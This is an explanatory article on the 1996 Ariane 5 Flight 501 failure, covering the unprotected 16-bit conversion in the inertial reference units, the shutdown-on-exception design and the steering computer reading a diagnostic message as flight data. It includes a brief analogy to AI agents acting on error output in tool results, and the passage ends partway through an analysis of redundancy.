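# Ariane 5 Flight 501 and error output read as valid data, from flight computers to AI agents

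## The launcher, its guidance computers and what was lost

Ariane 5 Flight 501 was the first launch of Ariane 5, the heavy rocket that the European Space Agency (ESA) developed to succeed Ariane 4. The rocket lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on the morning of 4 June 1996 and behaved normally until about 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition. It then swerved, broke up and exploded. The failure destroyed the four satellites of Cluster, an ESA mission to study how the Sun affects the space around the Earth. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million dollars, and the delay to the programme at one year. Press figures are often nearer 500 million dollars.

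An independent board under the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions took about five weeks to find the cause. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) attributes the loss to a software fault and reports that the engines and structure were sound. The unit that measured the rocket's orientation failed to convert a number that was too large for the new format. It shut down and sent a description of its own failure over the line that normally carried flight data. The steering computer used that description as a measurement and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

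Flight times are measured from H0, the start of the main engine's ignition sequence. Lift-off came 7.5 seconds later, so the "37 seconds" in most accounts include only about 30 seconds in the air. By then, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), the rocket was 3,500 metres up and moving at 857 kilometres an hour.

### The cost

The published sums disagree largely because they measure different things. In September 1996 ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the financial impact of the failure at 288 million ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. That was just under 1.9 billion francs at the exchange rate of the time, so Le Lann's figure probably has the same basis. If so, it is the extra cost of qualifying Ariane 5, which involved the test flights and reviews that clear a launcher for commercial service, and is a poor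 guide to the value of the hardware that fell into the swamp. By December ESA (1996) had raised the estimate to 313 million ECU. Of this, 124 million came from money already set aside for Ariane 5, 84 million from the contractors and the income from a commercial payload, and 105 million from new contributions by the participating states.

Press reports use the figure of 500 million for two different costs. Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* gives 500 million dollars as the cost of the Cluster programme. Wilkie (1996), in *Bang! went $7bn research, pounds 500m in kit, 10 years' work*, reported that the rocket and payload together had cost around 500 million pounds, or about 760 million dollars at the article's exchange rate. *The Ariane 5 explosion*, an analysis of the faulty conversion, gives 1,200 million German marks, which is roughly the same as Wilkie's figure.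 None of it was insured. A research student who had hoped to use Cluster data for a doctorate told Wilkie that "no commercial insurer would touch it".

The second Ariane 5 had been due to fly in September 1996. It took off about thirteen months late, on 30 October 1997, according to ESA's *Ariane 5, a new success story begins* (1997). De Dalmau and Gigou reported in *Ariane-5* that recovery crews found most parts of the four Cluster satellites in the savannah and marsh east of the launch pad, but none was still fit to fly. The Cluster scientists waited until July and August 2000 for replacements to launch. ESA ended that mission in September 2024.

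### From gyroscope to nozzle

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling its engine nozzles, which required continuous measurements of its velocity and its attitude (the direction it pointed). The measuring equipment sat in the vehicle equipment bay, a cylinder 5.4 metres across on top of the main stage.

Measurement starts in the inertial reference system, abbreviated SRI after its French name. Its laser gyroscopes sense rotation and its accelerometers sense acceleration. These sensors form a "strap-down" platform, meaning they are fixed to the rocket's body and turn with it, so their raw readings show only how the rocket is turning and accelerating at each moment. The SRI's computer must add up the rotations to get the present attitude, and the accelerations to get the present velocity. If the computer stops, these running totals are lost. Lions gives the difficulty of recalculating attitude as the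 reason a restart in flight was not feasible.

The SRI sends its angles and velocities over a shared line, the databus, to the on-board computer (OBC). The OBC runs the flight program, which calculates how far the rocket has strayed from its intended attitude and what correction is needed. Its commands pass through servovalves to hydraulic actuators, which swivel the nozzles of the two solid-fuel boosters and of the Vulcain, the liquid-fuelled main engine. Swivelling a nozzle pushes the rocket's tail sideways, which turns the rocket. The gyroscopes measure the turn, the SRI sends new figures, and the cycle repeats.

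As long as the measurements are accurate, each pass round this loop makes the error smaller. If they show a tilt that does not exist, the flight program creates an error by ordering a real tilt in the opposite direction, and if the sensor unit has stopped working, no later measurement reveals the mistake. Other instruments on board could not take the SRI's place. Colin O'Halloran, a British member of the inquiry board, said in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that without the inertial data the rocket "would have been essentially flying blind".

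For this reason Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. The OBC steered by data from the active one. The other was in hot standby, operating in parallel with its own sensors and running totals so that it could take over at once. A spare left switched off until needed would have been useless, because on earlier Ariane models the normal alignment of an SRI, in which it finds vertical and north while the rocket stands still on the pad, took 45 minutes or more.

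If the OBC detected that the active SRI had failed, it immediately switched to the other one, provided that the other was working properly. As Lions states it, this rule covers the loss of one SRI but provides no other source of steering data if both fail.

The launcher also had two OBCs, and ESA's *Ariane 5 vehicle equipment bay* describes everything in the bay as duplicated. The SRI's design was practically the same as that of the unit on Ariane 4. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the system, made by the French firm Sextant Avionique, had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

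### What the databus carries

Ariane 5 used a type of databus that the United States military had standardised for aircraft in the 1970s. ESA's *Mil-STD-1553* explains that one device, the bus controller, starts every exchange, and the other devices send or receive data only when it commands them to. The data travel in "words" of 16 bits, each bit being a 0 or a 1.

The Department of Defense's *Aircraft Internal Time Division Command/Response Multiplex Data Bus* (1978) allows those 16 bits to carry data "in any desired form" that fits the word and message formats. A receiving terminal must check that each word opens with the right synchronising pulse, that the electrical coding of its bits is valid, that it has 16 bits plus a parity bit, and that the parity is odd. The sender sets the parity bit so that the total number of ones is odd; if interference flips one bit, the total becomes even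 and the receiver can reject the word. These checks cover only the transmission, so a word can pass all four and still be meaningless to the program that uses it.

The 16 bits 0100100001001001 can be read in several ways. As a whole number, they are 18,505. As two eight-bit text characters, they are the letters "HI". Boeing's *MIL-STD-1553 Multiplex Data Bus Word Formats* (1981), a guide for designers of such systems, also describes a control word whose first five bits select a function, and lists 01001 as the code for "test". The bits themselves don't show which reading is right. A separate interface control document specifies each word's signal, units, scale factor and limits, and the engineers at both ends build their programs to match it. If the sender puts something else in a word's position, the receiving program will still apply the agreed reading unless somebody has given it a way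 to tell the difference.

The SRI's diagnostic data had the form of flight data but absurd values. James Gleick's New York Times Magazine article, *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance*, describes the numbers as looking like "bizarre and impossible flight data". The bus standard's checks cover only the form of a word, so they would not catch such values.

Software built around language models can have the same weakness. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds whatever it returns, the tool result, to the conversation, usually as text. The model then produces its next step from the conversation. If the query failed, the tool result may be an error message, a placeholder or an incomplete record. Flight 501 is a precedent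 because the OBC, like an agent, acted on whatever arrived where data should be. However, the flight program could interpret each word of data in only one fixed way, whereas a language model can, at least in principle, recognise an error message.

### Numbers that do not fit

The trouble on Flight 501 began one step earlier, inside the SRI, with the conversion of a number from one format to another.

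The original value was a 64-bit floating-point number. As in scientific notation, some of the bits hold the significant digits and others hold an exponent, which sets the position of the point. The usual 64-bit layout gives about 16 significant decimal digits and reaches values around 10^308, far larger than any speed or angle of a rocket.

The target was a 16-bit signed integer, which holds only whole numbers. Sixteen bits have 2^16 = 65,536 possible patterns. Half represent negative numbers and half represent zero and the positive numbers, so the range runs from −32,768 to 32,767. This format takes a quarter of the space of the original, and within its range the conversion loses only the fraction, so 20,000.4 becomes 20,000. But 40,000 is too large to represent. *The Ariane 5 explosion* expresses this limit as a precondition. The instruction that converts x is correct if x lies within the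 range, and there is no guarantee about the result if x lies outside it.

A program can handle a value that is too large in several ways. It can keep only the lowest 16 bits, which turns 40,000 into −25,536 without any warning. It can substitute the nearest value that fits, here 32,767, and continue with a number that is wrong but has the right sign. Or the machine can raise an exception instead of completing the operation.

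An exception is a signal that an instruction could not produce a valid result. The program's normal sequence stops and control passes to a handler, code that the programmers wrote for such cases. Depending on how it was written, the handler might supply a substitute value, abandon that one calculation and let everything else continue, or stop the whole processor. In the SRI the exception was an Operand Error, which occurs when a number does not fit the format it is being converted to. O'Halloran, who worked through the source code and the machine code for the board, described it as a flag that the processor set to true. He said that setting the flag did not in itself cause the failure, and that later logic in the software found the flag and treated it as a sign of broken hardware.

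Programmers can also prevent the exception by testing the value before they convert it. The test adds a few instructions to each conversion. If a flight computer has little spare capacity, that is a reason to leave the test out wherever the value looks certain to stay small.

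## Design choices made before the flight

The conversion that overflowed on Flight 501 was part of the SRI's alignment function, which served no purpose after lift-off. It was still running half a minute into the flight because of a requirement written more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane models.

### Fifty more seconds of alignment

On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. Five seconds before the end, the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the count between those two points, they could still launch soon afterwards, as long as the SRI did not need a fresh alignment, during which a short launch window might close. The engineers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, the time the ground equipment needed to regain full control of the launcher. The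 Lions report calls such a hold "rather unlikely". Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989, on Flight 33.

In his talk *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?*, the French computer scientist Berry (1996) explained that the program kept writing values to permanent memory, including the horizontal velocity, which is very low on the ground, and read them back when the countdown restarted. Ken Garlington, an American flight-control engineer, inferred that the SRI had a "pseudo" alignment mode, which kept calculating corrections without applying them. Under either explanation, the results had no effect on the flight unless the calculation itself went wrong.

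Ariane 5 entered flight mode later, three seconds before H0. The function was due to run for 50 seconds from then, until H0 + 47 seconds, which included about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature. Ladkin (2005) writes in *Ariane notes*, a mailing-list message about a later paper by O'Halloran, that controllers would have called off an Ariane 5 launch after such a late hold anyway.

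The project kept the function for commonality with Ariane 4. Lions presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well unless they had to, and 57 successful launches supported that view. Berry gives a similar reason, that leaving the code running seemed simpler and safer than stopping it. Berry did not think this necessarily foolish, and a command to stop the function would have been new code taking effect around lift-off. Le Lann is more critical, arguing that debugged software is of little use if it does not do what the new rocket needs, and that engineers should be able to drop one task from a modular program without disturbing the rest. Le Lann asks whether the reluctance to change the Ariane 4 software meant that it was not modular.

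The step that failed may already have been unnecessary on Ariane 4. According to Ladkin's summary of O'Halloran's account, the first Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyroscopes, and its quick-alignment function was written in assembly language. Engineers later replaced that unit with one based on laser gyroscopes and rewrote its software from scratch in the programming language Ada. They kept the old requirement, including the step that later failed, although it made little sense for laser gyroscopes. The inquiry board's best guess was that the step had been included for the mechanical ones.

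Ladkin concludes that the engineers reused a requirement, not software. That seems right for the move from the old Ariane 4 unit to the new one, but the Ada software then went onto Ariane 5 practically unchanged, so the engineers reused both. O'Halloran also suggests, in the team's defence, that it may not have been clear that Ariane 5 could do without quick alignment when the team wrote the requirements, because later design decisions may have made it redundant.

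This defence does not explain why the function ran after lift-off. Nobody can resume a countdown once the rocket has left, so Ariane 4 would have lost nothing if the function had stopped at lift-off. The alignment calculation also assumes that the launcher stands at a known, fixed position. In flight, the function treats the rocket's real movements as sensor errors. One of its results, the horizontal bias BH, was meant to indicate how precise the alignment was, and it rose with horizontal velocity.

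### Seven variables and the 80 per cent target

While designing the SRI software, the engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception. They found seven variables at risk of an Operand Error during conversion from floating point to integer. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH. The project told the board that it had not protected all the conversions because the SRI computer had a maximum workload target of 80 per cent. The engineers left these three unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

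The reasoning was wrong for BH. The Lions report found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values BH could reach if alignment continued after lift-off. Several partners at different contractual levels had made the decision together. The source code did not mention their justification, which made the assumption hard for an outside reviewer to find.

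palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, an article on the French community site LinuxFr, reproduces a scan of the code. It matches the board's description of an unprotected conversion close to protected ones. The simplified version below, with English names instead of the French abbreviations, handles the vertical bias, BV, and then BH. Comments follow the double dashes.

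```ada
-- BV: scale the value and put it in a 32-bit integer
Count := To_32_Bit_Integer (Vertical_Bias / BV_Step);
-- test it before storing it in 16 bits
if Count > 32767 then
   Stored_BV := 32767;      -- too high: store the maximum
elsif Count < -32768 then
   Stored_BV := -32768;     -- too low: store the minimum
else
   Stored_BV := To_16_Bit_Integer (Count);   -- it fits
end if;

-- BH: scale the value and convert it to 16 bits at once
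Stored_BH := To_16_Bit_Integer (Horizontal_Bias / BH_Step);
```

Both pieces of code divide the original number by the size of one step of the 16-bit scale, which gives a count of steps. Suppose the count is 40,000 in each case. For BV, the program first stores 40,000 in a 32-bit integer, which can easily hold it. The program then tests whether the count is larger than 32,767. It is, so the program stores 32,767 instead and continues. For BH, the program tries to convert 40,000 directly to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold it, so the processor raises an Operand Error and the program never stores a result. The scan contains a second such pair, in which a variable labelled DON has the test and its neighbour DOE does not.

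The protected version also produces a wrong number. The stored value is 7,233 too low, and nothing in these lines records the substitution. A true value of 400,000 would also be stored as 32,767. For BH this would have done no harm if, as Lions reports, alignment served no purpose in flight. However, Le Lann describes BH as an input to the nozzle commands, which is hard to reconcile with Lions's account. For a variable used to steer the rocket, clamping would have given the OBC a false measurement that looked normal.

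Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, points out that airborne systems commonly convert values to 16 bits to prepare them for a 16-bit databus, and thinks BH was a likely candidate for output. Garlington illustrates the scaling with invented figures, in which the designer allows for a bias between −25 and 25 and expects at most 20 on Ariane 4. Each integer step then represents about 25/32,768, or 0.00076, and a bias of 20 becomes roughly 26,214, well below the limit. On this scale, the 40,000 in the example above corresponds to a bias of about 30.5, which is outside the allowed range. A scaling that leaves enough margin for one rocket can therefore overflow on another, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether it will.

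Processors differ in how they handle a value too large for its destination. Contributors to a newsgroup discussion believed that the SRI used a 1750A, a processor type standardised by the US military. McCabe (2009), in *Ariane 5 Failure from 1996*, quotes the 1750A's rule for this conversion, under which the destination keeps its old contents and the processor signals an overflow. McCabe believed that a program could mask that signal. If so, ignoring the error would have left an out-of-date number rather than a clamped one.

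The workload target is a normal precaution, since a real-time computer needs spare time to finish every task before its deadline. But Le Lann asks "Why 80%?" and what properties the engineers had proved by keeping to it. Berry makes the more damaging objection that, if the aim was to save processor time, the engineers could have saved far more by removing the alignment code from the flight than by leaving out a few range tests inside it.

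Berry also said that the French space agency, CNES, had ordered a check of this code for overflows, and that the check covered everything except the line that failed. According to the board, the analysis did identify BH, but the people who considered it misjudged the risk. The board had the project's documents, whereas Berry was working from the published report, so the board's account is probably more accurate.

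### Shut down on any exception

The SRI's specification required the same response to every kind of exception, and the supplier built the unit accordingly. The unit had to indicate the failure on the databus, store the circumstances in an EEPROM (a memory chip that keeps its contents without power) and shut down its processor.

This procedure makes sense for a random hardware fault. If a memory chip breaks in one of the two SRIs, any angle that unit calculates afterwards may be wrong, and a slightly wrong angle is dangerous because the OBC has no obvious basis for rejecting it. The other SRI has its own chip, which almost certainly still works, so the faulty unit should stop at once, leave a record for the engineers and let the OBC switch to the other SRI.

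Berry describes a rule of space engineering that a failure is not serious if the system detects it. Berry considers this perfectly rational for mechanical parts, which usually work at first and then wear out. Software does not wear out, so an error that appears in flight was in every copy from the beginning. Lions likewise traces the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The programme's engineers considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault.

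The rule also applied regardless of where an exception arose, so an overflow in a leftover alignment calculation had the same consequence as a fault in the attitude calculation. Lions suggests that the SRI computers could instead have kept sending their best estimates of attitude. That would have been much better for the BH overflow, since both units were otherwise working. It is less suitable for the broken memory chip, where the best estimate may be a meaningless value formatted as a measurement. A safe policy would have had to treat the two cases differently, for example by abandoning only the calculation that failed.

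Le Lann identifies two unwritten assumptions behind the design. The first was that at most one SRI computer would fail during a flight. The second was that a failed computer would stop sending output, which engineers call "crash-only" behaviour. The specification contradicted the second assumption by requiring a failed computer to indicate its failure on the same databus that carried the flight data. The published inquiry report does not describe what form this indication was supposed to take.

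Le Lann argues that a complete design would have listed every kind of message that could reach the OBC and assigned each to a task. The flight program would have received flight data, and a separate task would have handled failure reports. Le Lann concedes that this would not have saved Flight 501, which had no working SRI left, but regards the omission as a fault that could cause a later loss.

### A specification without a trajectory

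The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. Lions gives no reason for this, and Furniss remarked at the time that the board did not elaborate on why nobody had tested the unit for the new launch profile. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, but Garlington infers that the partners assumed the two rockets' early flights were much alike.

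The omission made the mistake about BH very hard to catch in a review. To check whether BH stayed within 16 bits, a reviewer had to know how fast the rocket would be moving sideways at each moment of the first 40 seconds. Reviewers at the SRI's supplier did not have that information in their specification. A reviewer from the main contractor could have obtained it, but Garlington observes that the main contractor had taken part in the decision to leave it out, and that the reviewer might even be the person who had made that decision.

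The SRI's specification also did not state the limits on use that resulted from how the supplier had built the unit, such as the largest BH it could handle. Lions argues that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have shown that the SRI did not suit the Ariane 5 trajectory.

Testers work from the specification, so the gap in it carried over into the tests. The supplier rigorously tested the SRI against physical conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it in a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Testers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration in a laboratory, but they can put the SRI on a turntable to imitate the rotations and feed it artificial accelerometer signals that follow the predicted flight. The Lions report states that this test would have exposed the failure.

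### The 1992 decision to simulate the SRIs

A second opportunity came at a facility where the company in charge of the launcher's overall design tested the flight control system as a whole. The most important tests were closed-loop simulations, in which the OBC issued steering commands, a simulated rocket responded, and the resulting motion determined the next sensor data. The engineers simulated the normal trajectory, trajectories with disturbed launcher and atmospheric conditions, and equipment failures followed by recovery. These simulations used much of the real equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the two SRIs. The facility used a real SRI only in some open-loop tests, in which the OBC's commands did not affect the next measurements. Those tests checked the electrical connections and basic communication over the databus.

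The original plan was to include the real units. The engineers could have mounted an SRI on a three-axis turntable and simulated only the accelerometer signals, which was accurate but quite expensive. They chose a cheaper method that simulated the signals from both the gyroscopes and the accelerometers. Either method would have run the SRI's complete software. In 1992 the project decided not to include the real units and gave four reasons.

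The most general reason for replacing the SRIs with simulators was that the SRIs were considered fully qualified by tests on the equipment itself. This was also the weakest reason, because those tests did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Lions report accepts that engineers may replace a unit with a simulator, but only after carefully checking that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out.

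Precision was a more technical concern. The accuracy of the OBC's navigation depended critically on the SRI's measurements, and the electronics that generated the test signals could not match the SRI's precision. The SRI also worked in periods of one millisecond and the simulation in periods of six, so the interface would have had to provide input for six SRI periods from each simulation step. That would have required more complicated electronics and possibly reduced precision further. Lions considers these arguments technically valid but thinks they led to the wrong choice. Engineers could have demonstrated the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation. The system tests were meant to find out whether the equipment worked together, and for that purpose a less accurate signal into a real SRI was clearly better than none.

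The project's other argument was that engineers can simulate failures with a model but not with real equipment. This argument has some merit, because engineers cannot make a healthy SRI develop a broken gyroscope 20 seconds into a test, whereas a model can imitate that fault on demand and repeatedly.

Cost may have been a factor. Berry supposed that the project skipped tests with the real trajectory because they were expensive, and FlightGlobal's *What went wrong* reports that Ariane 5 received Ariane 4 units "for cost reasons". The four reasons that Lions lists do not include cost. The board concluded that there was "a definite risk" in treating the SRI as validated by its own qualification tests or by its use on Ariane 4.

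A model of the SRI produced the output that its programmers expected from an SRI on a given trajectory, so simulating more flights with it could not have revealed the problem. Unless the programmers had copied the alignment software into the model, it had no BH to convert and could not raise an Operand Error. When the model simulated an SRI failure, it sent the OBC a failure signal that the programmers had chosen, so the test did not show how the OBC would respond to the diagnostic pattern from a real unit. For this reason, Le Lann insists that engineers must first establish how closely a simulator matches the real system. After the accident, investigators ran the actual SRI software on a computer with the trajectory data from Flight 501, and it failed just as it had in the air.

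## The flight: from a failed conversion to full nozzle deflection

Controllers held the countdown at seven minutes before ignition because visibility at Kourou was too poor when the launch window opened at 8:35 local time. The sky cleared as forecast, and the main engine ignited at 9:33:59. Lions found nothing in the countdown or the weather related to the failure.

The rocket then flew for about 31 seconds before it broke up. Most of the times below come from the Lions report. The times for lift-off and the booster nozzles come from ESA, which gave them two days after the accident, and the time for the start of guidance comes from de Dalmau and Gigou.

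| Seconds from H0 | Seconds from lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10.5 | Both SRIs enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment still to run |
| 0 | −7.5 | The Vulcain engine ignites |
| 7.5 | 0 | The solid boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 25.7 | 18.2 | The guidance function starts |
| 36.7 | 29.2 | The backup unit, SRI 1, stops |
| about 36.75 | 29.25 | The active unit, SRI 2, stops |
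| 37 to 39 | 29.5 to 31.5 | The booster nozzles swing to their limit, followed by the Vulcain nozzle |
| 39 | 31.5 | The rocket breaks up and its destruct system fires |
| 42 | 34.5 | The last telemetry reaches the ground |
| 47 | 39.5 | Alignment would have switched itself off |

### Ten seconds too long

According to de Dalmau and Gigou, after 30 seconds (probably counted from H0) the rocket was 100 metres lower than planned and flying at Mach 0.53, or 53 per cent of the speed of sound, instead of Mach 0.56. Both figures were within specification, and the steering allowed for the shortfall.

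From about H0 + 22 seconds, the hydraulic pressure in the actuators of the Vulcain nozzle also began to fluctuate, roughly ten times a second. Lions concluded that this was unrelated to the failure. De Dalmau and Gigou attributed it to buffeting, in which the airflow shakes the rear of the rocket. Later tests confirmed the effect and showed that the oscillation would not grow out of control even in extreme cases.

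Throughout this time both SRIs were still running the alignment function, and BH was rising with the horizontal velocity, five times as fast as on Ariane 4. BH had stayed below the 16-bit limit, with a margin, for the first 40 seconds of flight on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it passed the limit after 29 seconds, 10.3 seconds before the function was due to stop. The sluggish start can't have caused the overflow, since a rocket that gains speed more slowly should reach the limit later, and a flight exactly to plan would probably have failed slightly sooner.

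The unprotected BH conversion raised an Operand Error in SRI 1, which shut down. SRI 2 failed in the same way about 50 milliseconds later, so the OBC had no working unit to switch to. Le Lann gives the interval as 72 milliseconds, but in the Lions report that is the length of one data cycle. The two units failed in consecutive cycles, which can easily happen when failures are 50 milliseconds apart.

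### How a diagnostic becomes an attitude

SRI 2 reported its failure on the databus, as its specification required. Lions states that part of the data it sent at that point was a diagnostic bit pattern, but the published report does not include the pattern. O'Halloran told Welcome to the Jungle that the message included where in the software the processor had set the error flag.

The LinuxFr article by palm123 gives two more specific descriptions, neither officially confirmed. In the article's own account, the SRI responded to the exception with a self-test of the databus, sending the words 5555 and AAAA alternately. These are in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits: 5 is 0101 and A is 1010. The patterns are useful for testing a line because neighbouring bits always differ, and alternating the two words flips every bit. The article also reports a contributor who had worked on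 Ariane 5 as recalling that engineers at the aerospace company Aérospatiale noticed, within hours of the accident, that error messages in ASCII, the standard code for text characters, had been travelling over the databus.

The flight program would have read either kind of word as a number and multiplied it by the agreed scale factor. The table below shows the result for three words. The real scale factors are not public, so the last column uses an invented one that maps the full 16-bit range to −180 to 180 degrees, or about 0.0055 degrees per step. The text "ER" is also just an example, taken from the start of a word such as "ERROR".

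| Word | Bits | As a signed integer | As an angle on the invented scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5555 | 0101 0101 0101 0101 | 21,845 | 120.0° |
| AAAA | 1010 1010 1010 1010 | −21,846 | −120.0° |
| "ER" | 0100 0101 0101 0010 | 17,746 | 97.5° |

AAAA is negative because its first bit is 1, which marks a negative number in this format. Its unsigned value is 43,690, and subtracting 65,536 gives the signed value, −21,846.

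All 65,536 possible patterns are legal numbers, so none is left to mean "this is not a measurement". The engineers would have had to reserve one for that purpose or send a separate signal alongside the data. A range check would have caught only some diagnostic words. On the invented scale, any two printable text characters give an angle between about 45 and 178 degrees, which a program could reject as absurd for a rocket half a minute after lift-off. But a diagnostic word equal to 91 would give half a degree, which is an ordinary reading.

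In the simplest steering programs, the commanded nozzle angle is proportional to the attitude error, so a large false angle can easily produce a command that exceeds what the actuators can deliver. The nozzle then goes to its limit and stays there. Apparent errors of 97 and 120 degrees would produce the same movement, so the full deflection on Flight 501 does not show which data words were on the bus.

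ESA described the nozzles swinging suddenly to their limit and mentioned no reversals. This is weak evidence that 5555 and AAAA did not alternate in the same position from one 72-millisecond cycle to the next. If they had, the apparent error would have changed direction about 14 times a second, and the nozzles would have received contradictory commands. The two words could instead have alternated between positions within one message, which would have given each measurement a steady false value.

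There are better reasons to be wary of the test-pattern version. The same passage puts the autopilot's takeover at the 37th second, but by then guidance had been running for 11 seconds, and the OBC had been controlling the rocket's attitude since before guidance started. It also describes a majority vote between the two SRIs and an internal model, whereas Lions describes a simple switch from one unit to the other. The recollection of O'Halloran, who worked on the evidence, fits text or a memory address more naturally than a bare test pattern, though a longer message could have contained all three.

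O'Halloran also says that other systems interpreted the diagnostic as a command to the nozzle actuators. According to the Lions report, which is more exact, the OBC used the diagnostic as a measurement and issued the nozzle command itself. The steering calculation may have worked as its programmers intended.

### Two seconds to break-up

The booster nozzles moved first and the Vulcain nozzle slightly later. With all three at full deflection, the rocket turned until its angle of attack (the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air) exceeded 20 degrees.

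A launcher flies almost exactly nose-first through dense air because it is strong lengthwise but much weaker against sideways loads. At 857 kilometres an hour and an altitude of 3,500 metres, assuming ordinary air density, the oncoming air exerts a pressure of roughly 24,000 pascals, equivalent to a weight of about two and a half tonnes on each square metre facing it directly. With the rocket at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, a considerable part of this load fell on its side.

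The load tore the boosters away from the main stage at about H0 + 39 seconds, a little over two seconds after SRI 2 had stopped. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the break in the electrical links to the boosters triggered the destruct system. The system worked as intended. The rocket was then about 4 kilometres up and 1 kilometre from the launch pad. Published altitudes range from 3,500 to 4,000 metres, mainly because they refer to different moments, and the rocket was covering nearly 500 metres every two seconds.

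### Tracing the sequence backwards

The telemetry clearly showed the nozzles moving, and the investigators worked back from that movement to the BH conversion. Within two days ESA said that the boosters and main stage had worked correctly and that the inquiry was turning to the electrical and software system. At about the same time, Daniel Mugnier, launch operations director at CNES, blamed the booster nozzles' movement on a false signal from the OBC, according to a news report that Dennison copied to a newsgroup.

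The origin of that signal was harder to establish. *Ariane V update* (Garlington, 1996) summarised an Aviation Week article from the week after the accident. In that article, Jean-Michel Desobeau, director of engineering at the launch company Arianespace, said that the OBC had "received or self-generated bad attitude information". Telemetry from the inertial units showed no failure, but the units' data reached the telemetry system and the OBC by different paths, so the OBC might have received different data.

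The telemetry had another gap. Lions reports that only the first SRI to fail could transmit the details of its failure to the ground. The backup, SRI 1, failed first, so the details were missing for SRI 2, whose output had steered the rocket. Presumably nobody had expected to need details from both. Lions's account is also hard to reconcile with the article's statement that the telemetry showed no failure, since SRI 1's details should have been there. Perhaps the analysts had not yet found them when the magazine went to press.

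The debris lay across an area of 5 by 2.5 kilometres. According to De Dalmau and Gigou, almost a hundred people worked on the recovery for several weeks, using helicopters and amphibious vehicles and giving priority to the two SRIs and the OBCs. By 14 June ESA could announce that the recovered equipment had revealed a malfunction of the inertial platforms.

Investigators read out the failure record that each SRI had stored in its EEPROM. O'Halloran began with the values in the processor's registers (its small internal stores), which pointed to diagnostic information. O'Halloran and a colleague then visited the company that had written the software, printed the code and compared the source and machine code with the flight telemetry. They recognized the output that had misled the OBC as a diagnostic message, and the location in it showed them where to look.

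The last check was the simulation using Flight 501's actual trajectory. The Lions report considers the whole chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt. For the SRIs this seems fully justified, because the memory contents, the code and the simulation all pointed to the same conversion. The evidence for what happened inside the OBC is harder to inspect. The simulation, as the report describes it, reproduced events only as far as the failure of the SRIs. The board consulted the telemetry but did not evaluate it independently. CNES processed it and Aérospatiale analysed it, and both had worked on the rocket. The technical report with the details had restricted circulation.

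Even so, a misread diagnostic explains why working nozzles swung to their limit immediately after SRI 2 stopped, although the rocket was flying straight. Le Lann rejects the board's conclusions about the underlying cause but accepts its sequence of events.

### If the computer had recognised the diagnostic

Lions judged that the mission was bound to be lost once the second SRI had failed, because nothing else on board could supply the rocket's attitude. The misreading therefore determined only how and how quickly the rocket was lost.

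An OBC that recognised the diagnostic could have discarded it and kept using the last valid measurement. De Dalmau and Gigou list a similar change among the later modifications to the SRI: if the processor shut down, the SRI would freeze its values at the last valid ones. On Flight 501 this would have avoided the violent false correction, but a frozen measurement can't guide a rocket for long. If the last reading showed a tilt of half a degree to the left, the OBC would order a small turn to the right and the rocket would straighten. The reading would still show half a degree to the left, so the nozzles would stay where they were and the rocket would keep turning right.

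Centring the nozzles would have avoided that error, but then nothing would have corrected for gusts or uneven thrust. The wind at lift-off was only about 1.5 metres a second, so the rocket might have flown on for some seconds, though no published analysis estimates how many. Minutes of powered flight still remained, so centring the nozzles could at most have yielded some extra test data.

The other possibility was to destroy the rocket deliberately. *Re* (Harris, 1996), a newsgroup reply by a senior engineer at an American training and simulation company, argues that a computer that detected the failure of both SRIs should have ordered self-destruction at once. Harris called it "blind luck" that the diagnostic produced an extreme correction, which broke the rocket up close to the pad. If the diagnostic had produced small, plausible corrections, they might have steered the intact rocket towards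 a populated area.

The danger was realistic, since the town of Kourou lies 15 kilometres from the pad, about a minute away at the speed the rocket had reached and less if it kept accelerating. Safety did not depend on the OBC alone, because ground controllers could also have ordered the rocket's destruction, as Harris acknowledged. But they would have had to notice a gentle deviation in time, whereas the OBC could have acted within a cycle or two.

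Harris also asked why the OBC kept using data from a failed unit when it had apparently detected the failures. It must have been able to detect that SRI 1 had failed, since Lions gives that as the reason it could not switch to it. The published report does not explain what the flight program was supposed to do when neither unit was usable, or whether engineers ever simulated the loss of both SRIs together.

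Only the SRIs themselves could have kept the rocket on course. Lions describes them as "still healthy" when they switched off.

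## Why the backup failed in the same way

A backup is useful only if whatever stops the first unit is unlikely to stop the second. The two SRIs ran the same software on the same trajectory, so the overflow that stopped one was bound to stop the other.

### What a second unit buys

Suppose each SRI has a chance p of 1 in 1,000 of failing during a flight. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic is general. If A and B are the two units, then

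P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

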